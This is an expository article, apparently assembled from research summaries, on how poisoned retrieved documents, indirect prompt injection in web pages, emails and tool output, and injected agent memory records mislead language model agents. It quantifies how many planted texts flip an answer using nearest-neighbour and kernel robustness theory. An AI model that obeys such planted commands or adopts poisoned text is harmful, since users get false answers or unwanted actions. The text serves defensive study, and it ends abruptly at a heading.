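# Poisoned retrieved text and nearest-neighbour inference in language model agents

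## How agents use retrieved text and how it can be poisoned

A language model agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task in steps, calling tools such as web browsers, databases and code interpreters, and often keeping records between sessions. The model was trained on a fixed body of text, which doesn't include later news or a company's internal files, so agents commonly look up the information they need. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches texts similar to the question and gives them to the model with the question.

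Anyone who can get a text into the searched collection has a chance of getting it in front of the model. A poisoned text is one that an attacker has placed or altered so that the system retrieves it and goes wrong. Some much simpler predictors label a new case by looking up the most similar old cases, and for these there are proofs about how many poisoned cases an attacker needs. If a language model treats retrieved text in roughly the same way, we should be able to learn something from those proofs about how many poisoned texts it takes to mislead an agent.

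### From the question to the answer

Suppose a customer asks an online shop's support agent how many days they have to return a laptop. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) divides the agent's process for answering into two steps, retrieval and answer generation.

Retrieval runs on embeddings. An embedding is a vector, a list of numbers, that stands for a text, so that similar texts lie close together. One neural network (the text encoder) produces an embedding for every text in the store. A question encoder, which may be the same network, produces one for the customer's question. The retriever then scores each stored text against the question. A common score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors,

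$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The k texts with the highest scores are the top-k, and only these go on to the model. Real systems often add a step here. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe a pipeline that also includes reranking, so the texts the model finally sees need not be exactly the ones with the closest embeddings.

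The software puts the retrieved texts into the prompt with the question and some standing instructions. The model then writes a reply or, in an agent, calls a tool, for example to look up an order or issue a refund. The tool's output goes back into the prompt, and the model takes its next step. Chu (2026) points out in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that this output typically arrives with nothing to indicate how far to trust it.

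The model can now draw on both its parametric memory, which is what it learned in training, and the prompt. The relevant ability for using the prompt is in-context learning, which means picking up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to the model's weights. Strictly, the term applies to worked examples, such as news items each labelled with a topic, whereas a retrieved passage such as a shop's help page has no label. To compare RAG with a predictor that learns from examples, we have to treat the answer each passage supports as its label, which is already a small idealisation.

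Suppose k is five and the retriever returns the texts below. The case is invented, and two of the five texts are an attacker's.

| Text | Return period it gives | Cosine similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Forum post, planted | 90 days | 0.90 |
| Second forum post, planted | 90 days | 0.88 |
| Help page | 30 days | 0.82 |
| List of common questions | 30 days | 0.80 |
| Terms of sale | 30 days | 0.74 |

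Nearest-neighbour prediction (k-NN) gives a query the most common label among its k closest examples. Here 30 days wins by three votes to two, so the margin (the winning label's lead over the runner-up) is one vote. A weighted version multiplies each vote by the example's similarity score, and 30 days still wins, by 2.36 to 1.78. Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026), in *The Alchemy of Thought*, tried both versions on text classification and found almost no difference in performance.

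Kernel regression goes further and averages all the labels, each weighted by its example's similarity to the query:

$$\hat y(q)=\frac{\sum_i K(q,x_i)\,y_i}{\sum_i K(q,x_i)}.$$

Here $x_i$ is an example, $y_i$ is its label, and the kernel $K$ sets how fast the weight falls off with distance. If we code "90 days" as 1 and "30 days" as 0, and let the weight grow as $\exp(s/0.05)$, where $s$ is the cosine similarity, the two planted posts hold about 82% of the weight among these five texts, and 90 days wins. So "a similarity-weighted vote" is a family of rules, and the choice of $K$ can determine whether the same two planted texts win.

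With a third planted post scoring 0.86, the planted answer would win even the plain vote. Only five texts are retrieved, so the new post would displace the terms of sale, and a three-to-two majority for 30 days would become a three-to-two majority for 90. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), which tests layered defences for RAG, notes that poisoned texts form a majority once they make up more than k/2 of the k retrieved texts, and that k poisoned texts can fill the whole window.

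This count depends on the local share, which is the fraction of poisoned items among those near the query. It does not depend on the size of the store or the fraction of the whole store that is poisoned. In one experiment, Zou and colleagues planted five texts per targeted question among 2,681,468 clean ones. That is about two texts in a million for each question, yet it is enough to fill a top-5 list.

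### False statements in a document store

The planted forum posts are ordinary false statements, and many people are in a position to write them. Zou and colleagues list malicious Wikipedia editors, people who post fake news or host their own websites, and insiders who can add to a company's private collection. They also cite an earlier estimate, which they call conservative, that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. A retrieval library such as FAISS, as *TriShieldRAG* notes, does not track who owns a document or who may write one, so any check has to come from the system around it.

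Here the attacker wants the model to give a particular wrong answer to a particular question, such as the wrong name for a company's chief executive, a recommendation of one brand over its rivals, or a false report of a bankruptcy. Zou and colleagues assume an attacker who can neither read the store nor query the model. The attacker also cannot inspect or query the retriever in their black-box setting, but has its parameters in their white-box setting, which is plausible because some products use a publicly available retriever. In both settings, a planted text must rank among the top k for the target question and then lead the model to give the target answer.

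Newer papers assume much the same attacker and still allow few documents. *InceptionRAG* (2026) allows a few fabricated documents, which might enter through Wikipedia edits or forum posts. *ToxicRAG* (2026) allows one document per question and explicitly leaves aside whether any given deployment would let an outsider add it. The same caveat applies widely, because experiments in this literature start with the text already in the store. Their usual measure is the attack success rate, here the fraction of targeted questions on which the system gives the attacker's answer. Not all attackers know the question in advance. Of the 64 attack papers that Xu and colleagues classify, 31 study attacks on unknown future queries or on records the attacker has yet to discover.

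Outside the laboratory the evidence is more mixed. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated false claims from a network of pro-Kremlin websites in 33% of answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a small audit run that April, found much less repetition. It tested four popular chatbots with 13 prompts, repeatedly and from two countries. Of 416 responses, 5% supported the false claim and 8% cited the network. The citations came almost entirely from narrow questions that closely matched the network's own stories and that reliable outlets had not covered, a gap the paper calls a data void. In the terms used above, the network had a high local share on these questions because there were few clean texts nearby to outrank. The paper acknowledges that its sample is small and that it cannot fully rule out invention by the models. Huo (2026), in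 *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, likewise reports that chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia, but that the AI summaries above search results did worse.

### Commands in web pages and tool output

An attacker can also plant an instruction in outside text that an agent reads while doing a task for its user. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) named this indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. The instruction can sit in a web page, a social media post or a code repository until a search retrieves it. It can also reach the agent without a search. Greshake and colleagues describe emails sent to an assistant that processes the inbox. More or less anyone who knows the address can plant instructions this way. They also showed that a browser's chat sidebar would take in instructions from the page the user had open,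 even when the user could not see them. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, counts instructions planted in an agent's tools, as well as in its data, as indirect prompt injection.

Attackers may want more than a wrong answer: Greshake and colleagues list theft of personal data, fraud, the spread of malware, distorted summaries and making the assistant unusable. The risk is greater when an agent has tools, because the attacker may want it to take an action, such as sending an email or deleting a file. Chu attributes the weakness to an inversion of trust. Agents are supposed to trust developers most, then operators, then users, and last the environment, meaning whatever comes in from outside. But most agents treat text from the environment as highly trustworthy.

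Google looked for such commands in Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. Its researchers searched for known phrases, had a language model classify the hits, and checked the results by hand. They found pranks, promotion of the site's own business, attempts to keep AI systems away, and a small number of efforts to steal data or wipe the reader's machine. Most looked like experiments by individual site owners. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The archive leaves out most social media, and the search would have missed unfamiliar wording, so the results cover only the commands that were easy to find.

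### Bad records in an agent's memory

Some agents store their own past work. In a typical design, described by Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, each record holds a user's query and the reasoning steps the agent produced for it. For each new query, the system fetches the k records with the most similar queries and places them before the new query in the prompt as worked examples. Using retrieved records this way is in-context learning in the strict sense, and it fits the nearest-neighbour picture better than retrieving documents does.

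In earlier attacks, the attacker could edit the memory directly. Dong and colleagues assume the attacker is only an ordinary user of an agent whose users all share one memory. The attacker asks questions that lead the agent to write bad records into that memory, and a victim's query later retrieves them. In their medical example, the attacker wants a query about one patient to retrieve another patient's prescription. Giving each user a separate memory closes that route but leaves others open. In *MemPoison* (2026), the attacker's text can enter through a shared conversation that a workplace assistant distils into a shared memory or, where each user's memory is isolated, through web pages, documents or emails that the user asks the agent to read.

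Businesses already try to plant favourable entries in assistants' memories. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 distinct prompts with this aim, from 31 real companies in fields that included health and finance. The companies hid the prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking a button opened the user's own assistant with a pre-filled request, part of which told it to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft counted attempts, and it reports that their effect varied between assistants and over time. The buttons combine two kinds of hostile content, a command that plants a memory record and the record itself, which does the lasting damage.

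### The argument from nearest neighbours

The case for applying the theory of simple predictors to agents has three premises.

1. Retrieval picks the stored items nearest to the query.
2. The model's answer is approximately a similarity-weighted vote over those items.
3. A poisoned item counts as one more vote.

Therefore the limits on poisoning nearest-neighbour and kernel methods apply to agents. Some of these limits are certificates, or proofs that the output cannot change while the attacker controls at most a stated number of items. For instance, if the five closest clean texts had all given 30 days, a plain majority vote would have a certificate of two, because two planted texts could displace only two of the five. The proof covers only the vote, so applying it to a language model is an inference that is only as reliable as its premises.

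Each of them could be false:

- Retrieval need not go by nearness. Emails and open web pages reach the model without any similarity search, and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, according to *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, loads some files directly and finds others by matching file names and text.
- The answer need not be a vote over the prompt, because the model also has its parametric memory. Narnoli and Surdeanu found that models behaved much like k-NN when the examples were relevant and drifted away from it when they were not.
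- A poisoned item need not count as one vote. Retrieval, as Greshake and colleagues put it, blurs the line between data and instructions, and a single command that the model obeys could outweigh any number of honest texts.

These failures would shift the result in different directions. Changing a model's answer might take more poisoned text than the vote predicts if its parametric memory is sound, and would take less if the model follows a planted command. If text reaches the model without a similarity search, there may be no neighbours to count.

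## How much poison a nearest-neighbour or kernel predictor can take

A plain vote among the k closest examples is the easiest predictor to analyse, because one poisoned example can take only one of the k places. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, worked out how many poisoned examples such a vote survives. Their attacker may modify, add or remove training examples, and may give the new ones any position and any label. Suppose label $a$ wins with $s_a$ votes and the runner-up, $b$, has $s_b$. The prediction provably stays at $a$ while the number of poisoned examples $e$ satisfies

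$$e\le\left\lceil\frac{s_a-s_b+\mathbb{I}(a>b)}{2}\right\rceil-1.$$

The half-brackets round up to a whole number. Jia and colleagues break ties by ranking the labels in advance and letting the higher-ranked one win, so the term $\mathbb{I}(a>b)$ is 1 if $a$ ranks above $b$ and 0 otherwise. Without this term, the formula gives $\lceil(s_a-s_b)/2\rceil-1$, which is correct when the attacker's label wins ties. The examples below make this safer assumption.

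The proof works by counting votes. Changing one example in the store changes at most one of the k neighbours, which can take one vote from the winner and give one to the runner-up. Each change therefore lowers the margin by at most two. After $e$ changes the margin is at least $s_a-s_b-2e$, which the limit on $e$ keeps above zero. The argument works for any distance measure and a store of any size.

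An insertion moves the margin by two only if it pushes a vote for the winning label off the end of the list. The third planted post in the laptop example did this by displacing the terms of sale. Jia and colleagues also consider a version in which every example within a fixed radius of the query votes. There a new example displaces nothing and moves the margin by only one, so an attacker who can only add examples needs about twice as many. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, found the same factor of two when they counted the changes needed to push a median past a threshold, and they note that a swap combines an insertion and a deletion.

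The bound is also exact. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, proved that an attacker who can replace examples needs $\lceil(s_a-s_b)/2\rceil$ replacements to change the prediction, one more than the certified number. The attacker changes the labels of that many neighbours from the winning class to the runner-up.

Unlike labelled images, many retrieved texts don't answer the question at all. Neither paper covers neighbours that abstain, but the same count applies, because changing one neighbour still moves each answer's total by at most one vote. With k = 5 and no votes yet for the attacker's answer, the count gives the following.

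| Votes for the right answer | Texts that state no answer | Poisoned texts the vote is sure to survive | Insertions that flip it if the silent texts rank last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

The last column assumes that the planted texts go to the top of the list. In the middle row, the first two planted texts push out only silent texts and leave the vote at three to two, and the third flips it. If the silent texts rank first, the planted ones push out honest votes from the start, and two are enough. In the bottom row, one is then enough because it ties the vote at one to one. So the certificate depends only on the number of votes, but the number of texts that an insert-only attacker actually needs also depends on the order of the honest texts.

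With k = 1, there is only one vote, so the margin is one. The formula gives zero regardless of how ties are broken, and a single poisoned example decides the answer if it is closer to the query than the nearest clean one.

### What a larger vote buys

Jia and colleagues used k = 5,000 on two standard image sets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (small colour pictures). They measured certified accuracy, the fraction of test images that the vote provably still labels correctly under a given amount of poison. They compared nearest neighbours with two defences that train many classifiers and let them vote. Bagging trains each classifier on a random sample of the data, while deep partition aggregation (DPA) splits the data into separate parts and trains one classifier on each. With 1,000 poisoned examples in MNIST, and the methods set to similar accuracy on clean data, the radius version's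 certified accuracy was 22.9% higher than bagging's and 40.8% higher than DPA's. Jia and colleagues' main explanation is that one poisoned example can corrupt several voters in bagging or DPA, but only one among nearest neighbours.

Part of the lead, 15.1% at the same level of poisoning, came from a second proof that considers several test images together. If the vote assigns two images to different digits, three poisoned examples might be enough to flip either one but too few to flip both, because deleting an example labelled "3" takes a vote from only one of the two winning digits. On CIFAR10, with 500 poisoned examples, the certified accuracy of k-NN rose by 43.0% when Jia and colleagues replaced hand-designed image features with those of CLIP, a network pretrained on 400 million images with captions. Presumably CLIP places images of the same kind closer together, which widens the margins.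 The comparison assumes that nobody has poisoned CLIP itself.

Gao and colleagues varied k on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The number of replacements or insertions needed to flip a prediction grew almost in proportion to k. Removing examples was a much weaker attack. With a large k, accuracy stayed at about 80% even when the attacker could aim 100 poisoned examples at each test image separately. A large k slightly reduced accuracy on clean data, and Jia and colleagues report the same trade-off. A larger vote includes neighbours that resemble the query less.

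They also attacked other kinds of model, including convolutional neural networks, by adding copies of the test image under its second most likely label. The networks did better than k-NN on clean data but worse under attack. Dropout and L2 regularisation, two common ways to keep a network from fitting its data too closely, didn't help.

All these results assume a fixed k. In practice people often tune k on the training data, so poison far from the query can change the answer by changing k, as Li, Wang and Wang (2023) note in *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN*. They included this effect when testing whether deleting some set of up to 180 suspect examples from MNIST would change a prediction. They could rule out a change for 75% of test images and found a set that caused one for 23%. On CIFAR10, with up to 150 suspects among 50,000 examples, the figures were 36% and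 64%. In both cases the suspects made up at most 0.3% of the training data. Tuning for accuracy probably favours a small k, which leads to thin vote margins. Poison can't change k if a developer fixes it by hand, but it might still affect the number of neighbours if an agent decides for itself how many texts to fetch.

An agent that reads five or ten texts gets little of the protection that 5,000 neighbours give. Even a unanimous vote of k texts survives only $\lceil k/2\rceil-1$ poisoned ones, or two for k = 5, four for k = 10 and nine for k = 20. The guarantee in *RAGSentinel* (2026), a recent defence for RAG, likewise assumes that poisoned texts make up less than half of the top-k.

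### Averages and their repair

When the answer to a question is a number, kernel regression returns a weighted average. Suppose five texts of equal weight give a return period of 30 days, and an attacker adds a sixth that gives 9,000 days. The average rises to 1,525 days, while the median stays at 30. The attacker could have produced any other average by writing a different number. Statisticians describe this difference with the breakdown point, the fraction of values an attacker must control to move a statistic as far as they like. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that it is zero for a mean and 50% for a median.

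Zhao and Wan (2023), in *Robust Nonparametric Regression under Poisoning Attack*, analysed this failure and a repair for it. In their model there are N examples scattered over a d-dimensional space, and each label $Y_i$ is the value of an unknown function at the position $X_i$ plus some noise. The function is smooth in the sense that it can't change faster than a fixed rate. The attacker sees everything, including the estimation method, and may rewrite the labels of up to q examples. Plain kernel regression fails here even if q is a tiny fraction of N, because nothing limits the labels. The repair replaces the average at a query $x$ with

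$$\hat\eta(x)=\arg\min_{|s|\le M}\sum_i K\!\left(\frac{x-X_i}{h}\right)\phi(Y_i-s),\qquad
\phi(u)=\begin{cases}u^2 & |u|\le T\\ 2T|u|-T^2 & |u|>T.\end{cases}$$

Here $h$ is the bandwidth, the distance beyond which an example has no weight, and $M$ caps the answer. The function $\phi$ is the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, so an example whose value is far from the current estimate has only a fixed influence on it. Using $u^2$ throughout would give the ordinary weighted average, and using $|u|$ would give a local median, which resists poison but settles on the wrong value when the noise is asymmetric.

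In the return-period example, with T set to 10 days, one false text moves the estimate from 30 days to 32, and four move it to 38. With five, there are as many false texts as honest ones, and every value between 40 and 8,990 days fits equally well. With six, the false texts outnumber the honest ones, and the estimate jumps to about 8,992 days unless the cap M stops it. The repair stops an attacker from winning with one absurd number, but not from winning by supplying more than half of the texts.

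Zhao and Wan show the same turning point in a simulation with 10,000 points on a line and a bandwidth of 0.05, so that about 1,000 points lie within reach of a typical query. With 500 poisoned labels concentrated in two places, half in each, fewer than half the labels in each neighbourhood are poisoned, and the repaired estimate follows the true curve. With 2,000, poisoned labels are the majority in both places, and the repaired estimate has a spike at each.

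For the average squared error of the repaired estimator they prove an upper bound which, up to a constant factor, is

$$\frac{T^2q}{N}\min\left\{\frac{q}{Nh^d},\,1\right\}+h^2+\frac{1}{Nh^d}.$$

The last two terms are the ordinary error of kernel regression on clean data. The $h^2$ term comes from blurring nearby values together, and the $1/(Nh^d)$ term comes from noise. The attack causes the rest of the error. Roughly $Nh^d$ examples lie near any one query, and the damage grows differently once q reaches that number. Below that number, the attacker does the most damage by putting all the poison in one neighbourhood, where it shifts the estimate by about $Tq/(Nh^d)$. Squaring this shift and multiplying by the volume of the neighbourhood, $h^d$, gives damage that grows as $q^2$. Above it, the attacker already controls one whole neighbourhood and can add damage only by spreading to others,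 so the damage grows in proportion to q.

Someone who wants a wrong answer to one chosen question cares about the error at the worst point, not the average over all points. The upper bound there is of order

$$\frac{Tq}{Nh^d}+h+\frac{\ln N}{\sqrt{Nh^d}}.$$

Zhao and Wan also prove minimax lower bounds, meaning errors that no estimator can avoid in the worst case. The bound is of order $(q/N)^{1/(d+1)}+N^{-1/(d+2)}$ for the error at the worst point and $(q/N)^{(d+2)/(d+1)}+N^{-2/(d+2)}$ for the average squared error. The proof compares two candidate functions, one flat and one with a small bump. The attacker rewrites enough labels around the bump to make the data look the same in both cases, so any estimate is wrong for at least one of the functions. The number of labels the attacker must rewrite grows with the volume of the region the bump covers times the bump's height. For a bump of radius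 $r$ this product is about $r^{d+1}$, which is why $d+1$ appears in the exponents of $q/N$.

These formulas depend heavily on the dimension d. With a poisoned share of one in a thousand, the first term of the worst-point bound is about 0.03 when d = 1 and 0.5 when d = 9, ignoring constants. Text embeddings usually have hundreds of dimensions, but real texts may occupy a part of that space with far fewer, so it's hard to say which d applies.

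With a suitable bandwidth, the repaired estimator matches the worst-point lower bound up to logarithmic factors. Its average squared error does not match the lower bound when q is large, because a concentrated attack leaves spikes in the estimate. Zhao and Wan remove the spikes by replacing the estimate with the closest function that satisfies the smoothness limit, which fills in a captured neighbourhood from the values around it. This correction brings the estimator close to the lower bound for any q. It relies on the true function changing slowly, but answers to similar questions can be quite different, as when the return period for laptops is a poor guide to the one for headphones.

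The bounds above assume that examples are reasonably dense everywhere. If the density can approach zero, the attacker can target the sparsest region, and for the worst point Zhao and Wan can prove only the trivial bound that the cap M already gives. In the extreme case, only one example is within reach of the query, and the attacker controls it. For average squared error, the attack term becomes $T^2q/N$ even for small q, so the attacker is no longer penalised for controlling only a minority of the examples.

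Moradi, Akbarinodehi and Maddah-Ali (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Nonparametric Regression*, reach more hopeful results for smoothing splines, which fit a smooth curve by penalising sharp bends. The spline's error goes to zero as the data grow, provided the poisoned fraction also goes to zero. If that fraction stays constant, no estimator can guarantee a vanishing error. The spline is a weighted sum of the labels, like plain kernel regression, but it tolerates the poisoning because Moradi and colleagues assume that the attacker's labels stay within a fixed range and that the examples are spaced evenly enough to leave no regions with few examples.

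The limited range matters for agents because many of their questions amount to a choice between two answers. If these are coded as 0 and 1, no label can be extremely large. The weighted average exceeds one half exactly when the answer coded 1 holds most of the weight, so kernel regression becomes a weighted vote. The attacker can no longer exploit extreme labels, the weakness that the Huber loss repairs, and must instead get most of the weight onto the wrong answer.

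### From the share of the store to the share nearby

Learners that use the whole data set, not only the examples near the query, face a similar problem. Gao and colleagues proved that learning remains possible if the poisoned share shrinks to zero as the data grow, even when the attacker knows which case the learner must predict next. If the share stays constant, the attacker can push the error towards 100% in some problems. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) made this more precise with a puzzle about coins.

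Suppose there are d coins, each with its own unknown bias. The learner sees n tosses, each of a randomly chosen coin, and must predict one more toss of one of the coins. The attacker knows which coin this is and how the toss came out, and may alter a share η of the n tosses. About n/d of the tosses are of the target coin, so if the attacker makes all ηn alterations there, the poisoned share of that coin's tosses is about dη. With 1,000 coins, controlling 0.1% of the data is enough to alter every toss the learner has seen of the target coin.

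With a single coin, the attacker can force an extra error of about √η. A learner that does well on clean data must switch its guess as the coin's bias rises from just below one half to just above it, over a range of about 2√η. Somewhere in that range, a shift of η in the apparent bias moves the learner's average guess by about √η, and the attacker chooses a coin with that bias. For d coins, the local share dη replaces η, so the extra error becomes about √(dη). Chornomaz and colleagues show that a learner that makes some random choices can keep its extra error close to this level, where d is its VC dimension, the largest number of points that its possible rules can label independently of one another. When some rule fits the clean data perfectly, the best achievable error is proportional to dη, according to *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (2022).

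If the biases of different coins are related, the learner can infer something about the target coin from the others, and poisoning only the target coin's tosses is no longer enough. Chornomaz and colleagues rule this out in their proof by drawing each bias independently. A language model's parametric memory could supply this kind of outside evidence about a question, so the coin puzzle is a worst case for an agent.

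### When the attacker chooses the position

The attackers in Zhao and Wan's paper and in Moradi and colleagues' paper change labels but not positions. Someone who plants texts for retrieval usually can't rewrite the honest texts, so a planted text adds a vote without removing one, unless it pushes an honest text out of the top-k. But they can choose positions, so they can put every planted text right beside the target, however few examples already lie near it. Since each kind of attacker can do something the other can't, the proofs of the regression bounds do not carry over to retrieval.

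An example's position can also give it more weight. Zhao and Wan require the kernel to stay between two positive constants inside the bandwidth, so that no example there counts for much more than another. Softmax weights, which transformers also use in their attention layers, grow exponentially with similarity. If an item with similarity $s$ has weight $\exp(\beta s)$ and β is 20, an item at similarity 1 weighs about 485 million times as much as one at 0.

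For two labels it's easy to work out how many poisoned items this takes. Suppose n clean items all have similarity $s$ to the query and all support the right answer, while m poisoned items have similarity $s+\delta$ and support the wrong one. The wrong answer wins when

$$m\,e^{\beta(s+\delta)}>n\,e^{\beta s},\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad m>n\,e^{-\beta\delta}.$$

Take n = 20 and β = 20, which is the same fall-off with distance as in the weighted version of the laptop example.

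| Lead of the poisoned items in similarity, δ | $n\,e^{-\beta\delta}$ | Poisoned items needed |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 54.4 | 55 |
| 0 | 20 | 21 |
| 0.05 | 7.4 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 |

Each further 0.035 of similarity halves the threshold, and a single poisoned item is enough once its lead exceeds $\ln(n)/\beta$, or about 0.15. At δ = 0.1, the attacker needs 13 items if β is 5 and one if β is 50. If β is 0, every item has the same weight, so the attacker needs a majority however close the poison is.

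Cosine similarity can't exceed 1, which also limits δ. If the clean texts have a similarity of 0.95, δ can be at most 0.05 and the attacker needs at least eight items. Clean texts that closely match a question protect the answer both by adding weight and by limiting how much more similar a poisoned text can be.

The calculation assumes that the predictor always gives the answer with more weight. If it instead picks an answer at random, in proportion to weight, the chance of the wrong answer rises gradually with each poisoned item. With n = 20, β = 20 and δ = 0.1, that chance is 27% with one poisoned item, 42% with two, 53% with three and 60% with four.

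### Five predictions for agents

If language models treat retrieved text roughly as these predictors treat examples, attacks on agents should show the following patterns.

1. The local share of poisoned text determines whether an attack works, and the share in the whole store doesn't. Adding a million documents on other subjects should make no difference. Adding honest documents on the same question should help, so a fair test has to keep the texts near the question the same while the store grows. Retrieval, at least, seems to behave this way. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026), five documents aimed at a query made up at most 0.14% of the corpus, yet they cut one retriever's ranking score on the SciFact collection from 0.465 to 0.183.

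2. Topics with little honest coverage are the cheapest to poison. With β = 20 and a lead of 0.05, the softmax count falls from eight poisoned texts against 20 clean ones to a single text against two. In a plain top-5 vote, thin coverage means that silent texts fill some of the places and the margin shrinks.

3. Success switches on at a margin. For any one question, planted texts should do almost nothing until they overtake the honest ones and should then succeed nearly every time. An attack success rate averaged over many questions will still rise smoothly, because the questions have different margins, so an experiment needs to group them by margin to see the switch. A model that samples its answers would blur it further.

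4. Closer poison needs exponentially fewer copies. This prediction separates softmax weighting from the plain vote, in which similarity matters only for getting into the top-k and has no further effect. Testing it means holding the list of retrieved texts fixed and varying how closely the planted ones match the question. The relevant similarity is whatever the model itself uses to weigh texts, and that may differ from the retriever's cosine score.

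5. The harm stays near the poisoned point, and a text that states no answer does none. A planted text about laptop returns should leave questions about delivery times alone. At β = 20, five poisoned texts that are 0.3 less similar to a question than the honest ones have about as much weight together as one-eightieth of an honest text. A text without an answer has no label to contribute. At most it can take up a place in the top-k that an honest text would have had, which may leave the agent with no answer but can't produce the attacker's. By this reasoning a text that contains only a command should be harmless as well.

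## When a transformer computes a nearest-neighbour prediction

Nearly all language models are transformers, a type of neural network that represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a vector and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Information moves between tokens only in the attention layers, so an example in the prompt can affect the answer only through them. Researchers have worked out exactly how this happens in small transformers, which sometimes compute one of the predictors analysed above.

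### Attention as kernel regression

Suppose each example in the prompt is a single token that holds a unit vector $x_i$ and a label $y_i$, and the query is a token that holds a unit vector $q$. A softmax attention layer scores each example against the query, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and returns the weighted average of the labels:

$$\hat y(q)=\frac{\sum_i e^{\beta\,q\cdot x_i}\,y_i}{\sum_j e^{\beta\,q\cdot x_j}}.$$

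The number β, which is part of the layer's trained parameters, sets how sharply the layer favours the best match. The formula is already kernel regression, with $e^{\beta\,q\cdot x}$ as the kernel. For unit vectors, the squared distance depends only on the inner product, so we can rewrite the kernel in terms of distance:

$$\lVert q-x_i\rVert^2=2-2\,q\cdot x_i,\qquad\text{so}\qquad e^{\beta\,q\cdot x_i}=e^{\beta}\,e^{-\beta\lVert q-x_i\rVert^2/2}.$$

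The factor $e^{\beta}$ is the same for every example, so it cancels. This leaves a Gaussian kernel, a bell curve around the query with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{\beta}$. A larger β makes the curve narrower.

Take one planted post and two honest pages from the laptop example.

| Text | Return period | Similarity to the query | Distance | Weight at β = 5 | Weight at β = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
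| Forum post, planted | 90 days | 0.90 | 0.45 | 44% | 99.96% |
| Help page | 30 days | 0.82 | 0.60 | 29% | 0.03% |
| List of common questions | 30 days | 0.80 | 0.63 | 27% | under 0.01% |

At β = 5, the two honest pages together receive 56% of the weight, so the layer favours 30 days. The prediction switches to the planted label at a β of about 7.7, and by β = 100 the layer returns that label almost exactly. As β grows, the closest example's weight relative to the others grows exponentially, so attention approaches 1-NN, the rule that copies the label of the single closest example.

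The vectors don't need unit length if the network has more layers. Shen, Hsu and colleagues constructed a five-layer transformer that computes Gaussian kernel regression exactly in *Understanding In-Context Learning on Structured Manifolds* (2025). The earlier layers compute the squared distances, and the last one takes the weighted average. They also trained transformers to predict smooth functions on a sphere and compared the last layer's attention with a Gaussian kernel. The average correlation was 0.86 with four examples in the prompt and 0.67 with 32. The lower figure is probably better evidence, since four points can easily correlate by chance.

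A trained layer can also learn its own measure of distance. In general, it scores an example by $q^{\top}Wx_i$, where $W$ is a matrix of trained parameters. The formula above is the special case in which $W$ is β times the identity. In *Transformers as Adaptive Kernel Learners across Tasks for In-Context Learning*, Shen, Cloninger and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on functions of five variables whose values changed only along two fixed directions. The attention weights had an average correlation of 0.76 with a Gaussian kernel that measured distance along those two directions, and 0.39 with one that used all five variables. This is one way a model's measure of similarity could come to differ from the retriever's cosine score.

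### Learning to copy the nearest example

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) proved in *One-Layer Transformer Provably Learns One-Nearest Neighbor In Context* that training can make an attention layer act as 1-NN. Their training prompts contain N points drawn uniformly from a sphere in d dimensions, and the layer must output the label of the point closest to the query. In the simplest case, the labels are randomly +1 or −1, so there is nothing to learn except this rule.

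The loss is the average squared difference between the layer's output and the nearest label. It isn't convex, so gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, might get stuck. Li and colleagues rule this out with a symmetry argument. Rotating all the points together doesn't change the task, so training can't favour any direction, and only two numbers in the parameter matrix change. One is the sharpness β, and the other suppresses the query's own token, whose label of zero would otherwise dilute the average. Both grow without limit, β more slowly, and the loss goes to zero.

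The proof assumes that the prompt contains enough examples relative to the dimension, and that training starts from a point where the layer already largely ignores the query's token. In simulations with 16 to 64 examples, ordinary training from a random start also converged to 1-NN.

A second theorem covers prompts that differ from the training data. The points must still be unit vectors and no label may exceed a bound R in size, but positions and labels can otherwise depend on one another in any way. Call the gap the amount by which the nearest example with a different label is further away, in squared distance, than the nearest example of all. After T steps of training, and up to a constant factor,

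$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat y-y_{\text{nearest}})^2\big]\;\le\;\inf_{\delta}\Big\{R^2N^2\,T^{-c\,\delta}+R^2\,\Pr(\text{gap}<\delta)\Big\},$$

where c depends on N and d. The first term is the weight that leaks to rival examples. It shrinks as a power of T because the sharpness grows roughly as the logarithm of T. The second term covers prompts in which a rival is nearly as close as the nearest example, where the layer may return a blend of the two labels. If every prompt has a gap of at least some fixed size, enough training makes the rounded output match 1-NN exactly.

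The theorem allows almost any arrangement of examples, including those chosen by an attacker. It guarantees only that the layer agrees with 1-NN, not that the answer is correct. In the table above, the planted post is nearest with a gap of 0.16, so a layer trained for long enough would reliably answer 90 days.

### Counting neighbours takes more than one pass

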